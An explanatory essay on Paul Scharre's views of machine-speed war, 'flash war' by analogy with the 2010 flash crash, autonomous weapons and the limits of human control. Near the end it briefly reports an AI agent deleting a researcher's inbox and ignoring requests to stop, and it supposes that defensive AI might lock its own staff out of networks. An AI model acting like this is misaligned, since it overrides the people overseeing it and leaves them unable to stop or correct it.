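# Paul Scharre on Machine-Speed War and Flash Escalation

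## What does Scharre mean by machine-speed war, and why does he expect it?

Machine-speed war is fighting in which sensing, deciding and acting happen too fast for a person to take part in each decision. The defence analyst Paul Scharre expects armed forces to drift towards it over several decades, because each will fear being slower than its rivals. He thinks such a war would be hard to control or end.

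Scharre served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan. He later led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American military policy on autonomous weapons. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. In *Army of None* (2018), he asks what happens when a Predator drone has as much autonomy as a self-driving car. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he argues that countries competing in artificial intelligence are competing over data, computing power, talent and institutions. He gave his fullest recent account of machine-speed war in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, released on 17 December 2025 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity.

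### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Klare (2018), in a review of Scharre's *Army of None*, reports that the book divides this process into an "engagement cycle" of searching for a target, deciding to engage it and engaging it. A weapon is autonomous only if it completes the whole cycle alone. A homing missile steers itself, but towards something a person has picked out, so Scharre classes it as semi-autonomous. At the Carnegie Council's *Army of None* event in 2018, he contrasted such missiles with the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can loiter for up to two and a half hours, search over hundreds of kilometres for enemy radars and strike the ones it finds. Whoever launches a Harpy does not need to know where the radars are, only that some are probably in the area.

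Military writers describe the human's role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can watch the system and stop it, and a human out of the loop cannot intervene in time. One machine can allow more than one of these arrangements. Klare describes an "auto-special" mode of Aegis, the radar and missile system on US warships, that puts the crew on the loop. The system launches missiles at whatever it has identified as a hostile plane or missile, but the crew can still abort. A human can also be present and still be out of the loop. Scharre's argument depends on this case, in which an officer might watch an entire engagement on a screen but be too slow to change any of it.

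### Two names for the extreme case

Scharre borrowed both of the terms he uses for war beyond human control. "Battlefield singularity" goes back to an article that Chen Hanghui, of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing, published on the website China Military Online on 18 March 2016. Chen wrote that combat would keep getting faster until it reached a "singularity", where the human brain could no longer cope with the changing battlefield and people would have to hand most decisions to intelligent machines. Kania (2017) explained the idea in English in *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS report with a preface by Scharre.

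In the spring of 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania found that this match had shaped Chinese military thinking about AI more than any recent war had. She attributed the idea of the singularity only to "certain PLA thinkers" (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) and saw no agreed theory of AI in warfare there, so the phrase should not be read as Chinese doctrine. The version she reported is also milder than Scharre's. In it, humans move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they keep final authority as planners and commanders while machines do most of the fighting. Scharre describes a tipping point after which humans have to be out of the loop altogether.

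The current sense of "hyperwar" comes from John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, who published "On Hyperwar" in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. The American Security Project, a US think tank, quotes their definition of hyperwar as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. They made their case through a series of vivid vignettes, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). Scharre credits the pair with more or less coining the term, but MeriTalk (2018) traces the word to at least the Second World War, when it meant war in several theatres at once. Scharre treats hyperwar and the battlefield singularity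 as the same scenario, although strictly the singularity is the point at which war becomes hyperwar.

### From ship defences to swarms

Scharre's account of machine-speed war starts with weapons that already exist. He told 80,000 Hours that countries have had air and missile defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles, rockets and shells can arrive too fast, and from too many directions, for people to respond. Once the crew switches the mode on, the system detects threats and shoots them down by itself. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system all work this way. In 2018, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with such defences. The automatic modes cover only the immediate surroundings of a ship, base or vehicle, and militaries have seldom used them in conflicts.

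The war in Ukraine has used drones in much larger numbers than this older automation. Tens of thousands were operating along the front when Scharre spoke in December 2025, but people flew most of them by remote control and the drones did not work together. Scharre stresses that 10,000 drones that each went out and found a target independently would be autonomous weapons but not a swarm. In a swarm, each drone changes what it does in response to the others.

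In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre argues that the limits of human cognition shape how armies organise people. A squad has roughly seven to fourteen soldiers, and each level of command usually groups three to five units of the level below. Few sports put more than a dozen players a side on the field, which he attributes to the same limits. One commander cannot give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers, so armies divide them into platoons, companies and battalions. In the interview he asked listeners to imagine football with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Humans could not play it without a completely different way of organising themselves. Software, however, might coordinate hundreds or thousands of separately moving drones, which could scatter when attacked, regroup, and strike from several directions at once.

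Scharre expects a larger change in command and control, the military's term for how it gathers information and directs its forces, than in drones. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, an October 2025 conversation with members of the forecasting group Sentinel, he gives the example of the US advance on Baghdad in 2003. American bombing had wrecked Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders kept reacting to positions that US troops had already left. A force that decides faster could put its enemy in that situation permanently. He also drew on computer games, where human players of StarCraft and Dota 2 have described constant pressure from AI opponents, without the lulls that occur in battles between people because people get tired.

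Scharre envisions a front where thousands of drones on each side react to one another, missiles are in flight, and AI systems keep finding new moving targets. He compares the humans to a coach on the sideline. They could change the general guidance or add new limits, but they could not step into the play. He expects this arrangement to develop gradually. At first, commanders would review plans drawn up by an AI system. Over time, they might notice that its plans were better than their staff's and check the AI's plans less.

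### Why militaries would give up control

US officers mostly say that they want humans in the loop, and Scharre believes them. But he argues that competition could override this preference. He repeatedly returns to a question that Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, asked at the Atlantic Council on 2 May 2016. If competitors "go to Terminators" while the United States still has machines helping humans, Work asked, and the Terminators make decisions faster, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?"

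Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, held that the best decisions would come from people and machines together, given the AI of the time. But machines acting alone decide faster, and in some fights the side that decides first can win even if its decision is worse. Scharre treats the result as a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave others less safe. One side automates to react sooner and the other automates to keep up, so neither ends up ahead and both have less control over their own forces. Scharre compares this to poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly from fear of French work on it and which added to the suffering of both armies without giving either much of an advantage. Stock traders went through a similar contest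 in speed, and sudden crashes were among the results.

Radio jamming also gives militaries a reason to make weapons more autonomous. A remotely flown drone depends on its link to the pilot, and by 2018 the United States had acknowledged that Russia was jamming American drones in Syria. Someone has to decide in advance what a drone should do if it loses that link. It could fly home, keep taking pictures, or attack a target that planners had chosen beforehand, as a cruise missile does. It is harder to decide whether the drone should attack a target nobody knew about, such as a missile launcher that is mobile so that the enemy can't predict its location. In December 2025 Scharre gave the example of drones attacking radars under heavy jamming, a task for which he saw no good alternative to autonomous weapons.

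Autonomy also reduces the need for pilots. Ten thousand remotely flown drones need about 10,000 people to fly them, but with autonomy, one person could launch 100 drones and tell them where to go and what to do. Pilots are scarce and take time to train, whereas software may be expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy onto another drone. As more of the skill moves from the pilot into the software, the case for building drones in very large numbers gets stronger, although people still have to manufacture them, transport them to the front and maintain them.

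Drones also weaken an old objection to weapons that search for their own targets, because a drone that finds nothing can come back. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern over the horizon for Soviet ships. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. Navy people told Scharre that they had struggled to say when they would use it, since a captain who did not know where the enemy was had little reason to use up one of a few expensive missiles to find out.

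Jamming and the shortage of pilots give an army reason to want weapons that work alone, but such weapons could still be slow. Scharre expects the fighting as a whole to outrun human beings because of the number of weapons involved. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (4 March 2026), he wrote that autonomy makes massive swarms possible, that these overwhelm human defenders, and that the defenders respond with more autonomy of their own, until nobody can effectively supervise everything the AI is doing. This extends the logic of a ship's missile defence to a whole front. The argument depends heavily on large cooperating swarms, since defenders would be under much less pressure to automate if such swarms proved impractical or easy to stop by simpler means.

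Scharre is wary of treating the outcome as fixed. He wrote in *Army of None* that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be the assumption that others might build them, and warned that this could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

### The arms race that he denies

In Scharre's view, none of this is an arms race in the academic sense. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rival nations, driven by the rivalry itself. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25.

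Scharre countered this with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department had $5 billion of AI-related research and development in fiscal year 2020, or roughly 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In the December 2025 interview, he rounded the figure to "about 1%" and added that this was "not even a priority". Wallace's test concerns growth, not share of the budget, but the conclusion still follows for that year because doubling AI spending would have raised the total budget by less than 1 per cent. The estimate is too old to show what the United States was spending by the end of 2025, and it did not cover China.

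He does accept an "arms race in speed", using the phrase in its biological sense, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gains on the other. Such a race might not show up in budgets as a spending race would, since a military can hand decisions to machines without spending much more than before. He also thinks loose talk of an arms race does harm, because a government that believes it is in one may skimp on testing to field AI systems first.

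### How soon, and how fast

In the December 2025 interview, Scharre forecast a much slower move toward a battlefield singularity than the interview's publicity suggested. The claim that "we are hurtling toward" one comes from the programme's summary, written by Rodriguez, and CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) repeated it.

Over the next five to ten years, Scharre expected more drones of more types, with somewhat more autonomy each year, and probably a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Much of the speedup would come from mundane office automation. The US Army, for instance, wants to spot targets in satellite images and get their locations to the artillery faster. This now takes hours and might come down to minutes. In 15 to 20 years, militaries might use small swarms for scouting or for striking targets that humans had approved, and autonomous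 weapons might be in wider use. Commanders would rely increasingly on intelligence reports compiled by AI. He foresaw "something approaching" hyperwar only after 30 or 40 years, and he qualified even that with "maybe."

Scharre made an exception for cyberspace. He thought attackers and defenders there would have to cede control to machines "much, much faster", because software already operates on networks and the pace is closer to that of financial trading.

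Scharre's long forecast reflects slow adoption by militaries, which he named in the same interview as the largest barrier, rather than doubts about the technology. He said that AI advances he had once tentatively expected in about 2040 were already happening. He kept the long forecast the following spring, writing in a March 2026 article that the change in warfare would unfold "over decades". He had been more doubtful in *Four Battlegrounds*, where he called warfare by AI-driven swarms across a whole battlefield "likely decades away, if at all".

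Even a hyperwar would take time, because AI does not make missiles or aircraft fly much faster, and Scharre sees only slow progress in propulsion. A missile might need 20 minutes to reach its target, and an exchange of missiles would last several hours, perhaps ending within ten. A ground invasion would take at least days and more likely a couple of weeks. A conflict could unfold in minutes only in cyberspace.

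"Machine speed" thus refers to the speed of decisions. A president would have hours to follow a missile exchange, but in that time the forces on both sides would choose targets and react to each other many times over. Scharre worries that political leaders would find their own militaries acting faster than the leaders themselves can decide.

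## How could a flash war start, and why might nobody stop it?

Scharre bases his idea of a "flash war" on the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US shares were already falling that afternoon when trading algorithms, reacting to one another, turned the decline into a collapse that lasted only minutes. He fears that the autonomous weapons of two countries could likewise react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can understand or stop it.

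### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account of the crash on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduced its summary, which gives times to the second.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern Time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average had lost about 2.5 per cent. Orders waiting to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

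At 2:32 on 6 May, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its algorithm was set only to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made a sale this large once in the previous year, when people placed some of the orders by hand and the software took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

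High-frequency traders, firms whose computers can buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batch. These firms seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up. In all, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, buying as well as selling. The fund's algorithm set its selling pace by trading volume, so this burst made it sell faster. The price fell about 3 per cent in four minutes.

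By 2:45:13, so few other buyers remained that the high-frequency traders were largely passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Orders to buy dwindled to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

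At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to climb. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. Prices turned around even though the original seller, the fund's algorithm, kept selling until about 2:51.

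Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off when prices moved too far, and the people deciding whether to restart them feared bad data or some catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

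Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used the CFTC's confidential trading records to examine whether fast traders were to blame. They concluded in a 2014 version that these traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The fast traders tended to take the last contracts available at a given price just before the price moved. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, the researchers measured this on the three days before the crash. High-frequency traders accounted for about 34 per cent of the selling to buyers with orders already waiting, but for 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before a price fell. This speeds up small price changes in a calm market, but on 6 May it made a steep fall steeper. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the fast traders' trading pattern as prices collapsed.

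This last finding matters for the comparison with war because it means the fast traders' programs could worsen the crash without malfunctioning. But the study is not an independent check on the official account, because the regulators drew part of that account from an early draft of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

Another explanation emerged in 2015, when the US Justice Department charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, as Scharre (2016) noted in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. The CFTC's head of enforcement said the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for the order imbalance behind the crash. Scharre concluded that automated trading had at least made the crash worse. Deliberate manipulation would also fit his argument, because in war an enemy would try to trick the other side's machines.

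### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre was using the phrase "flash war" by April 2015, when Defense One published his *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*. He then meant the worst that could happen if many autonomous systems malfunctioned together. His 2016 report focused more on rival systems interacting in ways that neither side had foreseen. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he compared flash war directly with the effect of fast trading on markets. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours that the interactions themselves might be too fast to control.

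A military can test its own weapons for malfunctions. But two fleets that each work as designed could still start a fight that neither government wanted, and this problem is harder to solve because neither military could discover it by testing only its own fleet.

Rival militaries are unlikely to test their swarms together. Scharre says that trading firms do not share their algorithms with competitors, partly because a rival who can predict an algorithm can exploit it. Militaries have the same reason for secrecy, with more at stake. Two rival swarms might therefore meet for the first time in a crisis.

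They might also behave badly in conditions their designers did not expect. Engineers call a system "brittle" if it works well within the limits it was built for but fails abruptly outside them. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed this flaw, although everybody knew where the line was. In war, an enemy would look for such weaknesses.

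All eight aircraft failed together because they ran the same software. A flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every other weapon of that type, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. Scharre therefore thinks militaries should consider what would happen if a whole fleet failed at once.

Scharre measures a weapon's danger by the damage it could do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person corrects it. He compares several weapons that might all use the same sensor to find radars and mistake a civilian object for one. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy searches for far longer, but it destroys itself on its first target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong targets until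 it ran out of ammunition.

### Normal accidents and the Patriot

More testing would reduce these risks, but Scharre does not think it could remove them. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some systems, if used enough, will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These accidents are "normal" in that sense, even if they are rare. Such systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways nobody has foreseen, and "tightly coupled", so one failure leads to the next before people have time to step in.

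Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Another valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

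Scharre's military example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March, a Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have marked the plane as friendly malfunctioned, a fault the Army had already seen in training. The battery could not fire without human approval, but the operator trusted the identification and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

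Commanders then kept Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April, another battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for a decision about whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched at once. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not establish why it had homed in on that aircraft.

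In March 2026, Scharre wrote for CNAS that humans had been "in the loop" in both cases. This is true in the Tornado case but only loosely true in the Hornet case, where the operator did not know he was authorising a launch. Both cases support his claim that a person can formally control a weapon without understanding what it is about to do.

The Patriots fired only 11 times in the invasion, so the two mistakes made up 18 per cent of their engagements. But about 60 batteries were operating while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that millions of encounters between them were possible. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 encounters would occur about 100 times in a million.

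The Patriot's record also shows people limiting the damage. Crews sat beside the launchers and could switch them off, and after the second accident the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. There was little escalation, since the victims were on the same side as the crews. The closest case came the day after the Tornado was lost, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody was killed. If the radar and the jet had belonged to hostile countries, the pilot's response might have started a battle.

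### An illustration: 30 shots in a minute

Suppose two countries each have a swarm of armed drones patrolling a disputed strait. The numbers here are invented. Each swarm answers every shot from the other with a single shot two seconds later. Each also has a supervisor who needs 60 seconds to notice the shooting, understand it and intervene. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. The other swarm fires back at two seconds, the first fires again at four, and so on. The swarms exchange 30 shots, 15 from each side, before either supervisor can act.

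The number of shots exchanged is the supervisor's delay divided by the swarm's. Swarms that replied in a fifth of a second would exchange 300 shots instead of the original 30. At the original swarm speed, supervisors who needed only half a minute would reduce the total to 15. If a person had to approve every shot, somebody would have had to look at the flare before the first drone could fire at it.

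Only the first shot is a mistake. After that, both swarms are responding correctly to real fire, and each supervisor sees an enemy shooting. Either supervisor could end the exchange alone by ceasing fire, because a swarm that only returns fire will stop when the other side does. But the supervisor who stopped first would have to accept the last hit without replying and guess that the other swarm was only returning fire.

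In the 2010 flash crash, the exchange halted buyers and sellers at the same moment. Scharre has argued since 2016 that war has no referee who can call a timeout, and this is his main reason for thinking that a flash war would be harder to stop. An order to cease fire might not reach the drones if the enemy was jamming their link. The supervisor of a distant swarm also can't disable it by hand, as a Patriot crew can with its launcher, and has to rely on software that the enemy may have hacked.

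### From a clash to a crisis

Thirty shots between drones would become a war only if governments responded, and they would have more than a minute to decide.

In his 2016 report, Scharre explains how the clash might start. A Harpy cannot patrol because it does not come back, so anyone who launches one has already decided to attack. An autonomous drone that can return could patrol before any fighting had begun. If it were armed and free to choose its targets, the decision to start hostilities might be left to software. Militaries could find such patrols attractive in a tense period because they put no pilot at risk and the drones could defend themselves even when jammed. A drone might then attack something that would be a legitimate target in wartime, even though its own commanders did not want a fight.

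The attacked government would have to work out whether its rival had ordered the attack, lost control of a weapon or been hacked. Its own records would show only that the other side had fired. An apology or a denial might not help much. Scharre makes this point about nuclear warnings. Soviet leaders could have used the hotline to ask whether the United States had launched missiles, but the United States would have denied it even if it had. Leaders who waited for better evidence would risk looking weak at home, and might lose more forces if the attack was deliberate.

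Scharre thinks people in the field can sometimes prevent this, because they can follow vague orders. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave the example of telling troops that they may use force to defend themselves, "but don't start a war". Soldiers may not know exactly what that means, but they can judge the situation they are in. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way, and thinks that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban Missile Crisis would have made it more likely to escalate.

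### Could a machine have done what Petrov did?

Stanislav Petrov is Scharre's main example of such judgement. Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch in a bunker outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. He knew the system was new and might not work. He also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations that should have been able to detect the missiles, but they had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he told his superiors the system was malfunctioning. He was right. The system's satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

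Scharre believes an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do". He acknowledged in 2016 that nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have reacted to a report of an attack. The incident also involved only one side's machines, so it is better evidence for the value of human judgement than for the danger of a flash war.

Rodriguez, his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, questioned whether the comparison still holds. She agreed that a system with fixed rules might have failed where Petrov succeeded. But she argued that developers can train modern language models to be flexibly cautious, and that these models contain a lot of information about what is at stake and how a nuclear attack would probably unfold. Such a model might also flag an attack of only five missiles as odd.

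"They might, maybe," Scharre replied, but he asked how reliably. AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike their training data, and there are no data on what a surprise nuclear attack looks like. Developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they have no comparable way to check a system that estimates the chance of an attack. If the system put the chance at 70 per cent and gave reasons, those reasons might not reflect how it had arrived at the number.

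He also described VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s meant to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent in, so the agents filled the system with worthless reports. Even a model that reasoned well could reach a bad conclusion from those reports.

Scharre's argument has changed. In 2016 he wrote that autonomous systems could not step outside their instructions and use common sense, although he allowed in a footnote that a future general AI might. In his reply to Rodriguez, he concedes that a model might reason as Petrov did, but argues that it is hard to know whether it would. This is a weaker claim, and part of it applies to people too, since no officer has experienced a nuclear surprise attack. Scharre also wants to keep humans in these decisions because they understand the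 moral stakes. He could have repeated his point about copied flaws, since two officers might disagree about an alarm, while two copies of one model would probably make the same mistake.

The disagreement also matters for flash war, because a machine that could apply an order like "don't start a war" as sensibly as a good officer, and within two seconds, might stop an exchange of fire before a human supervisor noticed it. Militaries would still need reasons to trust it. In his March 2026 CNAS article, Scharre mentioned a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent rapidly deleted the researcher's inbox and ignored requests to stop.

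Scharre would still use AI in a crisis like Petrov's. He suggested training a system to produce arguments that an alarm is false, so that it could prompt officers to check for a training tape in the computer, a research rocket or a faulty sensor. The officers would then decide whether the attack was real.

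## Does the evidence support the picture?

A flash war on the scale Scharre fears would require armed forces to let machines make far more decisions than they do now. They have been slow to do so, and Scharre himself gives many of the reasons.

### Why armies change slowly

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that officers first have to imagine a different way of fighting. Red tape then keeps new suppliers out, and a military that buys the technology still has to work out how to use it. He compared this to a chief executive who buys every employee a chatbot subscription, which changes the business only when the staff discover what the chatbot is good for.

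Professional identity also slows adoption. US Air Force pilots wear flight suits to fly Reaper drones from something like a cockpit on the ground. The Army flies similar drones from the same manufacturer but calls the people who fly them operators. It adopted automatic take-off and landing earlier, and it has been more open to letting one person control several aircraft. But the Army is attached to its own ways too, and during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan it sent its drone operators overseas even though the Air Force was flying its drones from bases in the United States. Scharre put the US military at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the leading AI companies in adopting the technology.

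Scharre doubts the view, held by some people in Washington, that China will automate faster because its leaders do not trust their own soldiers. The Chinese officers he talks to are also sceptical of AI and want humans to supervise it. He worries more that China's military, feeling behind, will put unreliable systems into service on orders from the top.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, sorts the obstacles to military adoption of AI into eight kinds, ranging from technical limits to oversight. Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. The best object-recognition models that can run on a drone's own hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions, and reasoning models run far too slowly on that hardware for combat.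 Every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one human pilot. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a company that makes autonomous drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". The limited progress on swarming is a problem for Scharre's forecast, which relies on large swarms to force defenders to automate.

Steckler also describes an alternative to autonomy that Scharre's account of jamming leaves out. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so the enemy cannot jam the link. But the cable does nothing about the shortage of pilots, and armies are also buying cheap partial autonomy. The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300 a drone. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A gain that large would give an army reason to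 buy the technology even if it had no interest in hyperwar.

Most of these obstacles are specific to peacetime or limited war. Steckler expects that a total war with a rival such as China would remove many of them, though the US might then have too little time to build the drones and retrain its forces. The slow pace of the past decade is therefore weak evidence of how armies would behave in the kind of war that worries Scharre most.

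### The war with Iran

The United States fought Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026 and struck more than 13,000 targets. American forces used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Steckler cites an official at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, who said that computer vision in Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

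At 5,000 targets a day, one officer checking all of them around the clock would have 17 seconds for each, while a hundred officers sharing the work would have almost half an hour. A human can therefore stay in the loop at this pace only if the military assigns enough people, and faster software makes it tempting to assign fewer. The campaign averaged about 340 strikes a day, which suggests that finding targets no longer limited the number of strikes.

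This falls some way short of machine-speed war, because the software sped up one side's planning for a conventional air campaign. Despite the faster planning, Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones during the war, and the United States had still not achieved its objectives in June, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). Scharre's argument depends on militaries believing that the faster side wins, and this war gives them little reason to believe it. It might still persuade a weaker country that it needs automated defences.

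Foreign Policy forecasts that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, will enter military work over the next few years in logistics, maintenance and offensive cyber operations. Apart from the cyber operations, these uses resemble the office automation Scharre predicted would come first.

### Would better machines still need human judgement?

Some scholars think the idea of hyperwar rests on a misunderstanding of what commanders do. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that by making prediction easier, AI makes good data and human judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what is worth predicting and how to act on the result. Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen went further in *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023). They argued that machine learning generalises from past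 cases, whereas command in war requires reasoning from limited evidence to the best explanation of a new situation. In their view, more data and computing power would not enable machine learning to do this.

Scharre accepts much of this. He gives the example of a drone watching someone in a dark alley. AI may soon be better than people at telling whether the person is holding a rifle or a rake. Judging whether someone with a rifle is an enemy is much harder, because civilians in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. He also thinks people will remain near the front, partly because short-range radio links are easier to protect than long-range ones.

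But the sceptics mostly argue about the quality of decisions, while Scharre worries that the faster side could win even with worse decisions. A general could agree with Goldfarb and Lindsay and still switch on an automatic defence when 500 drones are a minute away. Their argument is stronger when applied to planning a campaign, where speed usually doesn't make up for a bad decision.

### Twenty minutes and two seconds

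The comparison with the stock market works only where weapons can respond to each other almost as fast as trading programs do. The two invented swarms, each firing back after two seconds, exchanged 30 shots in a minute. If two countries instead fired missiles with a flight time of 20 minutes, and each waited for a hit before firing back, 30 shots would take ten hours, long enough for their presidents to telephone each other many times.

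Leaders do not have the whole flight time to think, however. They may want to reply before the missiles land, especially if the missiles threaten their own silos. Scharre notes that leaders facing a nuclear warning have only minutes, which gives them a reason to launch before they know whether the warning is true. In a conventional war, hundreds of missiles might also be in the air at once, too many for any leader to consider one by one.

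Weapons also run out. In the flash crash, trading firms could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely, but a drone with four missiles can fire only four times. A clash between swarms would probably end once they had used up their weapons, unless someone sent more drones. The comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because stock exchanges cancelled the worst trades afterwards, while losses in battle can't be reversed.

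This leaves a few places where a flash war looks possible. Scharre is most concerned about drones from rival countries operating close together in contested areas, such as the South China Sea or the Taiwan Strait. The drones would not need to be autonomous weapons to cause an incident, since an uncrewed boat could do so by steering itself into another vessel.

Automated missile defences are another candidate, although two systems that only shoot down incoming missiles would not fire at each other. They become dangerous when one misidentifies an aircraft as a missile, as the Patriot did, or when the other side's drones treat its fire as an attack.

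### Cyberspace and NotPetya

Cyberattacks have no flight time. Scharre says that Russian cyberattacks have in some cases taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Malicious software has also long operated beyond its makers' control. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. It spread through networks cut off from the internet, where nobody could send it instructions.

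NotPetya is the best-known case of such software spreading too far. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It copied itself between computers and soon reached companies far from Ukraine, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. It even infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

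NotPetya shows that an automated weapon can do enormous harm outside its target before anyone can react. It does not show escalation, because the damage came from one program copying itself, and a flash war needs two sides responding to each other. The response to NotPetya came from governments and was slow. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack, and the United States then imposed sanctions.

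A closer parallel would require defenders to let software strike back automatically. Scharre expects automation to come sooner in cyberspace, but he also suggests that defenders may hold back for fear that an AI system will treat their own staff as the weak point and lock them out of the network. If so, cyberspace may see more runaway attacks like NotPetya and fewer two-sided exchanges.

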